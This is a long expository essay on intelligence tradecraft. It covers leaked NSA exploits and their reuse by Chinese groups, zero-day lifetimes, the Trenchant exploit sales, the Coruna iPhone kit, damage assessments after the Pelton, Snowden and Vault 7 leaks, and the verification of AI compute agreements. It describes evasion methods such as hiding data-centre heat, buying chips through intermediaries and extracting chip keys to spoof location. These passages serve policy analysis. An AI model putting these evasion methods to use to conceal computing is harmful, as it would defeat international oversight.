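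Check Point found evidence that APT31 had built Jian from a sample of EpMe, so independent discovery is unlikely. The company suggests that APT31 captured the sample during an American operation against a Chinese target, on a third party's network that both sides were watching, or by breaking into the Equation Group's own infrastructure. Check Point got the 2014 date from samples of the program, which is weaker evidence than Symantec's record of an attack on a particular day. Even if Check Point is off by a year, APT31 had the exploit well before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

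Both companies think an American operation may have exposed the tools. Unlike a satellite camera, an exploit has to reach the target's computer to work, and a skilled target may keep a copy.

### When were the tools compromised?

For the flaw that Buckeye shared with the leaked exploits, the response lag is minus 31 days counted from the publication in April 2017 and at least 348 days counted from when Buckeye acquired the tool. For Jian, the lag is between two and just over three years. All these figures are correct because each outsider learned of the tools at a different time, and a tool that several groups obtain separately has no single compromise date.

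The useful date differs for users and intelligence agencies. A Windows user was at risk as soon as the first hostile group had a working copy. The NSA lost its exclusive use of the flaw then, but may not have known. The CIA, for instance, learned that it had lost its own hacking tools only when WikiLeaks published them in 2017.

The earliest known date can also change as laboratories examine old attacks. Buckeye's head start became public in May 2019, more than three years after the attack in Hong Kong. Anyone who measured the lag before then would have counted from the Shadow Brokers leak and got a figure that was far too short. There may be earlier copies that no laboratory has found.

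APT31 and Buckeye could have protected Windows users in China by reporting the flaws to Microsoft, but they would then have lost the use of the flaws themselves. They apparently preferred to keep the flaws for their own attacks, even though this let the Americans go on using them, much as the KGB left the Berlin tap running to protect a spy. They may also have watched for the tools on Chinese networks, a countermeasure that outsiders would not see.

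### How long an exploit lasts

Agencies that find a software flaw must decide whether to keep it secret or tell the software's maker. That decision depends partly on how soon someone else will find the flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND tried to measure how soon that happens in a study published a few days before the March 2017 patch.

RAND examined more than 200 zero-day flaws from one vulnerability research group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017). An average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws stayed undisclosed for less than 1.51 years, and another quarter for more than 9.5. Building a working exploit typically took about 22 days. The Intercept (2017) reports that severe flaws did not become public sooner than minor ones, and neither did flaws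 in widely available software. An agency would therefore struggle to predict which of its exploits it was about to lose.

RAND also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of flaws each year. If that rate is constant, the chance that a given flaw is still private after *n* years is

0.943^*n*.

Over 6.9 years, a flaw has about a 67 per cent chance of staying secret, so roughly one in three would become public. The risk is much greater for a whole stockpile. An agency with 20 flaws would have a 69 per cent chance of losing at least one within a year (1 − 0.943^20), provided that the discovery of each flaw is independent of the others.

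The rate of rediscovery may not be constant. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk in the first 90 days at less than 1 per cent, whereas a constant rate would make it about 1.4 per cent. Herr and Ablon (2017) warned in a later conference talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the choice of period can significantly change the estimated chance of rediscovery.

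Low rediscovery rates seem to favour keeping flaws secret, because telling the maker would protect few people from a rival about to find the same flaw. But Lawfare points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about rivals who find a flaw and say nothing. RAND's sample was also small and came from one supplier. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disputed the lifetimes as well, saying that the average was closer to one year and the maximum about three. He may have been describing newer flaws, since he also thought that patching had become much more common in the previous five years or so.

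The larger problem is that RAND's 5.7 per cent rate describes independent discovery. APT31 copied the American exploit EpMe rather than finding the flaw itself, and the Shadow Brokers obtained many tools together. An agency that relies on RAND's figure would underestimate its losses if rivals often capture its exploits in use. A single theft can also compromise the whole stockpile in a day, so it is badly wrong to assume that losses are independent.

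### The Trenchant sales

Governments also buy exploits from private companies, whose staff can sell them to someone else. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris. He admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant intended the software only for the US government and selected allies. A judge sentenced Williams on 24 February 2026.

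The court's account of the offence gives unusually good dates. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) reports that Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. About 30 months later, in October 2024, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry, which found no break-in. He made another sale in June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, and confessed that August.

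An exploit that the software's maker might patch next week is worth less than one that will last for years, so the broker's contracts left the seller with some of the risk of a patch. The broker paid part of the price once it had confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. In one contract, Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

Williams also recognised some of his code in use by a South Korean broker, but still sold at least one more tool to the Russian broker, Operation Zero. The US Treasury, quoted by MeriTalk, said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. It is not publicly known what that user did with them.

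The damage is harder to establish. Williams estimated Trenchant's loss on just two of the tools at $35 million, and prosecutors sought that sum in restitution. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* that the court ordered him to pay $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he already owed. Prosecutors said the tools could have given access to millions of devices. His lawyer replied that Williams had chosen the tools least likely to cause harm. Court papers do not identify the flaws the tools exploited, so outsiders cannot check whether or when anyone patched them.

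### An iPhone kit with three users

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) reports that a kit of 23 iPhone exploits passed between three users in less than a year. A customer of a surveillance company was using parts of the kit in February 2025. By that summer a suspected Russian espionage group had placed it on Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors. At the end of the year criminals operating from China were using the complete kit on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not tell how the kit had moved between them but suspected a market in second-hand exploits.

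Apple had fixed each flaw in the kit by the time Google saw Coruna exploit it, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Apple patched one of them on 22 January 2024, about 13 months before Google caught the surveillance customer using it and almost two years before the scam websites appeared. As with EternalBlue, attackers profited from users who had not updated. In March 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was still ordering federal agencies to patch three of these flaws.

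The criminals may also have used artificial intelligence to adapt a kit they could not have built. The developers of the exploits had documented them carefully in native English, but the program that stole the cryptocurrency contained messages in Chinese. Google thought a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, might have written some of them. The messages don't show whether AI helped anyone find the flaws.

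The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the software behind Operation Triangulation, a campaign that spied on the iPhones of dozens of Kaspersky employees and that the company exposed in June 2023. It also concluded that the same author had written the exploits for the core of the phone's operating system in both. Two of Coruna's five exploits of this kind date from after the exposure. The code also checks for the test version of iOS in which Apple fixed the flaws Kaspersky had reported, and it supports processors that Apple released in late 2023. The developers evidently recovered within months of losing the earlier exploits.

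Kaspersky did not name a state. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* relays press reports that point to the United States, including a claim by two anonymous former L3Harris employees that Trenchant developed at least part of Coruna. Neither Google nor Kaspersky has confirmed this. The court papers do not identify the components Williams sold, so they do not establish whether any of them ended up in the kit.

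## How agencies assess the damage from a compromised method

An agency that learns of a leak has to find out which of its collection methods still work, usually without being able to question the people who now know about them. American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments* dates it to 27 June 2014. The directive requires a damage assessment whenever an actual or suspected compromise might harm national security. If the secrets belong to one agency and affect no other, that agency's head conducts the assessment. Otherwise the affected agencies work together.

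An agency may also carry out an equity review, which lists what it may have lost and whose programmes the loss affects but includes no analysis. The damage assessment must go further by identifying the compromised information, explaining how it got out, looking for foreign involvement, estimating the harm, and recommending ways to prevent another loss.

The harm can be "actual or potential", so an assessor can satisfy the directive by describing what an enemy might do with a stolen document, without showing that any enemy has seen it.

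### From access to harm

The directive doesn't explain how to determine whether a missing document means a collection method has been lost. In practice, assessors need to know what the leaker could access, what they took, how much of it reached the target, what the target understood and changed, and what replacing the method will cost.

Who had access is the easiest thing to establish, because agencies usually record who can open which safe or log in to which network. It is harder to establish what someone took, though some cases leave a good inventory. On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3E surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed in China. Investigators knew roughly what the plane had carried, and the 24 crew members could tell them what they had thrown out before landing. The *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* found that the crew had got rid of most of the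 cipher keys, but that China had gained sensitive eavesdropping equipment and large volumes of technical data. The historian Jeffrey Richelson, in The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), thought the intelligence losses might not have been seismic.

The later steps of a damage assessment rest on weaker evidence. If a newspaper publishes a secret, the agency knows it has reached the watched party, but a secret sale may stay hidden until someone confesses or defects. Outsiders can rarely tell what the watched party has understood. A drop in what the method yields may indicate a countermeasure, but such drops have many causes. Engineers can estimate the cost of a replacement fairly well, but only after someone has decided which methods are lost, so their estimate depends on all the earlier uncertain judgments.

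The uncertainty compounds with each step. Suppose assessors are certain that a leaker could reach a document. They are 80 per cent sure that he took it and, given each previous step, 80 per cent sure that it reached the watched party, that the party understood it, and that the party changed its behaviour in response. The chance that the leak led to a countermeasure is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. So even when every step is likely, the conclusion that it did may be more likely wrong than right.

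### Pelton's debriefing

The NSA had a rare chance to ask a spy, Ronald Pelton, what he had sold. After a jury convicted him in 1986 of betraying the Okhotsk cable tap and other secrets, prosecutors and the defense agreed to a long delay before sentencing so that the agency could question him. He hoped cooperating would get him a lighter sentence.

The debriefing lasted from July to December. The interrogators had no stolen documents to work from, so they had to reconstruct conversations up to six years old. At one point they used a technique close to hypnosis. He lied at first, but gave a fuller account after they confronted him with polygraph results that indicated deception. The NSA then learned of losses it would never have thought to ask about.

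A list of everything Pelton had worked on would not have shown the agency which parts he had sold. But his own account also had weaknesses, because hypnosis can produce false memories, polygraphs are unreliable, and a prisoner awaiting sentence has reason both to seem helpful and to play down the harm. And he could not know how much his inexpert questioners in Vienna had understood.

The NSA's director, William Odom, had already told the court in a classified declaration that Pelton's disclosures amounted to a "virtual tutorial" on American signals intelligence. He wrote this before the trial and the debriefing that followed, which could best establish what the Soviets had learned, so he was relying largely on what Pelton had known and what he had admitted to the FBI. Odom was probably right, because it later emerged that in 1983 Pelton had told the KGB nearly everything about his job.

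The FBI told the judge that Pelton had cooperated, but he still received the maximum sentence of three consecutive life terms plus ten years, which gave later convicted spies less reason to talk.

### Counting Snowden's documents

American investigators could not question Edward Snowden, who was in Russia, so they depended on computer records. Six months after the first articles, according to WGBH (2013), officials had spent hundreds of hours on the problem and still did not know "all of what he took". The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Lie About Edward Snowden That Just Won't Die* quotes an interview with Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA at the time of the leaks. He explained that the agency could count the more than one million documents Snowden had "touched" and might have downloaded, but had no accurate way to count what he had taken with him.

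In public debate, people soon treated the number as fact. The Register (2015) traced the claim that Snowden stole 1.7 million files to talking points that officials had given politicians. In June 2014 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that Snowden apparently hadn't taken as much as officials first thought, because "a lot of what he looked at, he couldn't pull down" (Lawrence Journal-World's *Snowden's impact being reassessed*). The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) nevertheless stated that he had removed 1.5 million documents, a figure that excluded 374,000 blank files.

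The Defense Department examined all 1.5 million documents to find the greatest damage they could cause. By June 2016 it had identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of them concerning military capabilities. The House Intelligence Committee warned that American troops would be at greater risk in a future war "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access" to the information about those capabilities, though that access is the hardest part to establish.

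The intelligence agencies sorted the Snowden documents into three tiers. The first contained documents that the press had disclosed. The second contained unpublished documents that forensic analysis indicated Snowden would have collected along with them. emptywheel's *One Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017) describes the third as documents he had accessed in some way. In 2014, The Daily Beast's *Snowden Took Less Than Feared* put the first tier at 300 documents and the second at 200,000. As of August 2016, less than 0.1 per cent of the documents had been published, which means fewer than 1,500. The agencies assessed only the first tier and did not plan to assess the rest.

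The committee complained that such an assessment could not cover all the damage. emptywheel's *Working Thread* (2016), a critic's notes on the committee's report, instead concluded that the agencies must have had some confidence that the unpublished documents were secure. A shortage of time or money could also explain the narrower review. A commander deciding which plans to change should assume the worst, as the Defense Department did, but a worst case is a poor estimate of what has happened. The narrower review gives a better estimate of the harm from publication, though it would miss most of the harm if a foreign service had copied the whole collection.

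The committee's evidence that Russia had received documents included a 2016 statement by a Russian member of parliament that Snowden "did share intelligence". The politician may not have known what the security services held and did not identify any documents.

Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, called the 1.5 million figure "nonsensical" because it treated access as theft (The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016)). Barton Gellman, a journalist who received documents from Snowden, made the same objection in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He quoted Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), as saying "we assume that he took" everything within reach.

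Gellman also asked what should count as damage. He and a colleague had shown that the NSA was tapping links between companies' data centres. When the companies encrypted those links, the agency lost a source of intelligence, but millions of people gained protection from anyone else tapping the same cables. Gellman had an interest in defending his own articles, but his point is still valid. The directive calls for an estimate of damage but not of any benefit.

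The intelligence agencies' Snowden assessment also left out his background and motive, whether he was a foreign agent, and how to improve security. The directive requires assessors to identify any foreign involvement and, where appropriate, recommend improvements. It also tells them not to interfere unduly with prosecutions, which may explain the omissions. To avoid such interference, the committee did not interview Snowden's colleagues or potential prosecution witnesses.

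There was even less evidence about the later steps. In July 2016 the CIA sent Congress a memorandum about decreased collection "possibly caused" by disclosures since June 2013. Emptywheel's *James Clapper's Latest Effort to Fearmonger about Snowden's Damage* (2016) reports that Clapper said in May 2016 that the government still could not be certain how much the leaks had harmed collection. The agencies had no estimate of the total cost. One study estimated what the NSA and CIA would spend on recovery over two years, but it left out damaged relations with foreign governments and companies, and the staff time spent on the inquiries. The committee thought the total would eventually reach billions of dollars.

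### The missing logs at the CIA

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing descriptions of CIA hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The task force could not narrow this range because the network that held the tools did not record what its users did. Users shared administrators' passwords, and nothing effective stopped them from copying files to removable drives.

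The task force had to infer some of the loss from what WikiLeaks published. It believed that WikiLeaks had all the data from two parts of the network. It had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, which held the finished versions of the tools, because the folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, hard to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older material when Gold held newer versions that were easier to exploit. This last reason holds only if WikiLeaks would have published its best material first, and it might have been holding some back.

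The CIA did not notice the theft for about a year. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. An assessment begins only when someone suspects a loss, so leaks that become public probably get far more attention than equally harmful ones that stay secret.

### Inferring a leak from falling yield

Assessors can also start with a drop in a method's yield and look for a leak that might have caused it, as American analysts reportedly did when KH-11 imagery deteriorated in 1978. How much suspicion a drop should raise depends on how common leaks are and how often yields fall for other reasons.

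Take an invented case. An agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a method leaked during the past year. A sharp fall in yield is 60 per cent likely after a leak and 5 per cent likely without one, perhaps because of bad weather or a broken receiver. Among 2,000 such methods, 100 would have leaked and 60 of those would show the fall. Of the 1,900 that had not leaked, 95 would show it anyway. The chance of a leak, given the fall, is therefore

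60 / (60 + 95) ≈ 39 per cent.

A fall in yield is 12 times as likely after a leak as without one, but the method has probably not leaked, because the chance of a leak was only 5 per cent to begin with. Steady yield would be only mildly reassuring. It would lower that chance to about 2 per cent, since 40 of the 100 leaked methods show no fall.

Suppose the agency also finds a second sign, such as crews covering equipment just before a satellite arrives. This sign is 50 per cent likely after a leak and 5 per cent likely without one, whether or not the yield has fallen. Of the 60 leaked methods with a fall, 30 would also show the second sign, compared with about 4.75 of the 95 unleaked methods with a fall. The chance of a leak rises to 30 / 34.75, or about 86 per cent. If the agency looks for the second sign and doesn't find it, the chance drops to about 25 per cent.

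This works only if the second sign is independent of other causes of the fall. If clouds reduce the yield of two satellites at once, the second fall adds almost no evidence, and the chance of a leak stays near 39 per cent. An analyst who counts it as independent evidence will become far too confident of a leak.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. After the first fall, a prior chance of 1 per cent would rise to only about 11 per cent, while one of 20 per cent would rise to 75 per cent. Counterintelligence officers who already suspect a spy may therefore reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same chart than their sceptical colleagues do. Agencies can estimate the rate of ordinary falls from their own records, but they have less basis for estimating how often yield falls after a leak, because they can use only the leaks they know about.

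### Who gains from a large estimate

Agencies often use damage assessments to support a prosecution. In 2005 the NSA assessed the harm from a *New York Times* article about warrantless wiretapping. Steven Aftergood, a researcher on government secrecy, told The Intercept (*NSA Started Investigating New York Times Original Warrantless Wiretapping Story*, 2015) that agencies do this routinely and include the result in the report they send to the Justice Department for possible charges. An official who wants a conviction has little reason to write that the harm was slight. Agencies asking Congress to pay for replacements have a similar incentive to blame a leak for the decline of a method that was already becoming obsolete. The committee wrote that some of Snowden's disclosures had accelerated "existing trends", so the whole cost should not be attributed to the leaks.

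Agencies also have reason to hide their own failures. Under the directive, the head of an agency normally assesses a loss that affects only that agency, and the security weaknesses that contributed to it should not usually be disclosed to foreign governments. The CIA's task force described security in the hacking unit as "woefully lax", but it wrote for internal readers. Part of its report became public only because it was evidence in a trial over the stolen tools, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

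Bruce pointed out that even an honest agency can't publish most of its evidence. In a December 2013 report, a Defense Intelligence Agency task force called the scope of the knowledge Snowden had compromised "staggering". The government released 12 of the report's 39 pages and withheld the entire impact assessment (South China Morning Post's *Pentagon report calls Snowden leak staggering, lacks specifics*). Transcend Media Service's *Pentagon Report* adds that the DIA defined "compromised" as "out of government control". By that definition, a file on a journalist's locked laptop is compromised even if no foreign government ever sees it.

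Outsiders cannot check the agencies' conclusions, such as Clapper's claim that Snowden had sped up the adoption of encryption by seven years. Officials' statements deserve more trust when they go against the speaker's interest, as did Clapper's 2014 admission that Snowden had taken less than officials feared and the CIA's account of its missing logs.

### Abandoning a method or watching the response

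An agency that suspects a compromise can shut the method down at once or keep it running and watch. Shutting it down prevents the watched party from using it to deceive the agency, and protects anyone who would be in danger if that party traced the operation. After Vault 7 the CIA shut down some operations, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. Hacking tools are especially risky to leave in place because a target who has read how they work can search its computers for them. The CIA's hacking unit had also failed to plan how to limit the harm if its tools were exposed.

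A satellite puts nobody on the ground at risk, and it may still produce useful pictures even when the target is hiding from it. Changing a satellite's routine can also show how much the target knows, as swapping the HEXAGON and GAMBIT orbits did. To test a cable tap, the agency could pick an event it already knew about from another source and check whether the conversations on the line matched it.

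The earlier probabilities can help with this decision. Let *p* be the chance that the method is compromised, *v* the monthly value of its intelligence if it is sound, and *d* the monthly harm from false information if it is not. Ignoring running costs and danger to people, the agency should continue if

(1 − *p*)*v* > *pd*.

At 39 per cent, continuing to use the method makes sense if deception would do less than about 1.6 times as much harm as the method does good. At 86 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.16. The agency can lower *d* by warning its analysts not to rely on the method alone, but this means telling more people that it suspects a leak.

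Shutting down a compromised method also signals that the agency knows about the compromise. If the agency learned of it from a spy inside the other government, a sudden shutdown might lead investigators to that spy.

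## Finding undeclared AI computing when the search methods are public

No treaty yet requires governments to declare their AI data centres, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) already describes ten ways to check compliance and gives examples of how a state might evade them. Publication weakens a method less when the method detects something the watched party cannot do without. Chips need electricity to compute, for example, whereas a missile can fly without broadcasting readable telemetry. A data centre's owner may still be able to disguise its power supply, at extra expense.

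Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the search is hard because a state can show inspectors a declared data centre but has no simple way to prove that it has no others. They would build an agreement around declared sites and use satellites, spies and power data mainly to detect undeclared ones.

### Chips leave a sales record

Most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Anyone with a large cluster of chips almost certainly bought them from a company that kept records. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*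 (2025), this probably applies even to classified government programmes.

A buyer cannot delete the seller's records but can buy through intermediaries so that the records list the wrong owner. Wasil and colleagues add that a state might make its own chips or use older ones.

Sales records also put an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. If manufacturers have produced *P* chips and inspectors have located *A* of them, at most *P* − *A* are hidden, unless someone is making chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would find owners for all but about a million of the other 4.5 million. A million chips is still enough for ten clusters of 100,000, and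 a five per cent error in the production figure could double the million or reduce it to zero.

### Electricity becomes heat

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so every data centre needs a power supply and a cooling system, and the largest sites need very large ones. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power three sites could supply to their computers in November 2026: about 1,037 megawatts (MW) at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, 946 MW at xAI's Colossus 2, and 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. About 80 per cent of these estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

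Researchers usually measure a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Satellites can easily photograph the power lines for such a site, and *An International Agreement* says it is unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried lines.

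A state could avoid the power lines by generating electricity on site. *Mechanisms to Verify* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. But a reactor typically releases about two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, so an on-site reactor would roughly triple the heat the state has to hide.

More efficient chips weaken both signals. Computing performance per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify*. At that rate, it would rise about 10.5-fold in five years, and the work of 100,000 H100s would need only about 12 MW instead of about 130 MW. A state that relies on its own less efficient chips benefits less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and a capacity of 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent,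 compared with about 1.3 kW for real H100s. Making chips domestically may therefore hide their purchase, but the extra electricity use and heat make the data centre easier to detect.

### What shows from above

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts recognise AI data centres by a combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and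 one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every test site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four sites are a small sample, but the result fits the change in cooling equipment. Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A site of 0.1 MW is also one of millions of commercial customers.

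Wasil and colleagues thought infrared cameras particularly promising because owners can move heat but cannot destroy it. They acknowledged that an owner might build underground or release the heat into a large body of water, which would spread it out and make it fainter. Some ordinary data centres already lack the most useful sign, which is cooling fans outside the building. Amazon's standard design has no obvious ones, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, which expects the design to become less practical as more power goes into each building.

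A watcher has more chances to spot a large data centre during construction, because it takes months or years to build and begins with cleared land. A builder could disguise the site as something else, as the Soviet Union did with its command posts at Chekhov and Sharapovo. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests following up suspicious images with inspections and with records from companies that supply specialised data-centre equipment. It also says that inspectors would struggle to find underwater sites or other hidden sites with strong security.

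Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 per cent. That is impressive for an organisation that works mainly from public sources, but it is little evidence of how well Epoch could find secret sites. Its searches usually start with a company announcement or a news story. For example, it found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building there, and recognised them because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. Someone building in secret would provide neither a public report nor a familiar design.

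### People who know about the site

A secret data centre needs builders and engineers, any of whom might talk. Wasil and colleagues note that a state can reduce this risk with strict secrecy and a small staff, but a small staff limits how much it can build. Publicity helps whistleblowing because potential whistleblowers need to know that someone will protect and pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. A determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Harack and colleagues consider such evidence too unreliable to support an agreement by itself.

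### How quickly Nvidia redesigned its chips

American export controls provide the best real-world evidence of how fast a company responds to published technical limits. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell chips to China if the chips exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. In early November Nvidia announced the A800. It had the same processing power as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, the level at which the limit applied.

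The lag was therefore about a month, but Nvidia had known roughly what was coming since 26 August, when the government sent it a letter restricting the A100 and any future chip of similar performance. Measured from that letter, the lag was about ten weeks. Both figures are short because Nvidia only had to slow down one function of an existing chip rather than design a new one.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection limit, which brought the A800 under control, and added one on processing power per unit of chip area. Within about three weeks the trade press was reporting the specifications of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. The department scores a chip's processing power by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scored

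296 × 8 = 2,368,

just under the limit of 2,400 that applied to chips of its type. The rule did not limit how fast a chip could read its memory, and the H20 read its memory faster than the H100 did, which made it good at running finished models.

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025. The United States had taken 11 months to respond to the A800 and about 17 to respond to the H20. It lifted the H20 restriction that July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

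In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. In April Epoch AI judged that the controls had loosened on paper but was unsure how much this would affect legal shipments.

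Nvidia's redesigns were lawful, and its customers and the US government could see what the new chips did, so the redesigns are poor evidence of how quickly anyone could conceal a data centre. They are much better evidence that companies build right up to a numerical threshold set by an agreement, and may do so faster than governments can revise it.

### Smuggling

Other buyers obtained chips they could not legally import. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, forecast that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, CNAS, 2025) estimates that the number in 2024 was likely about 140,000, with a very wide margin of error.

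Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Its 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. If every allegation were true, the total smuggled would be 375,000 if 80 per cent had been detected, or three million if only 10 per cent had. Epoch AI considers detection rates across this range and also allows for false allegations and failed deliveries. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. Journalists can find these dealers because reselling the chips is legal in China and dealers need customers.

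In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through an intermediary, and said that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These are allegations, and the missing chips did not necessarily go to China.

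Large-scale smuggling took much longer to develop than the A800. CNAS thought volumes were still fairly low in late 2023, a year after the first rule, and reporters found widespread sales in the summer of 2024. But Chinese companies could buy the A800 legally until October 2023, so they had less reason to smuggle. The lag was probably under a year when counted from the rule that ended those sales.

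Once the smuggling networks existed, they could move large quantities of chips quickly. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of chips into China in roughly three months after the H20 restriction of April 2025. The restriction may not have caused all of this trade, since the most popular chip was the newer B200, which China had never been able to buy legally.

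Smugglers benefit from limited official oversight. An expert cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* said that American export officials have no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes certifying distributors and requiring approved shipping companies to report to those officials.

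### Checking where a chip is

A chip could also report its own location. Satellite navigation does not suit chips inside data centres, so *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key, which proves the chip's identity, and sends it back. The signal has to go both ways and cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply that takes *t* milliseconds therefore comes from at most 150*t* kilometres away.

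If a chip that should be in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of the server. That rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make a distant chip seem closer. The method is not very precise, because every millisecond of delay in the network or the chip adds 150 kilometres to the radius. With enough servers nearby, it can often confirm the country, but it cannot identify the building.

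This reasoning assumes that the response comes from the right chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the chip's key, which could let another device respond in its place. They propose identifying chips by small hardware differences instead, and achieved up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. An offline chip cannot respond at all, but Harack and colleagues caution that AI chips often break down, so a missing response is weak evidence of cheating. They also caution that armed forces will not want to reveal where their chips are.

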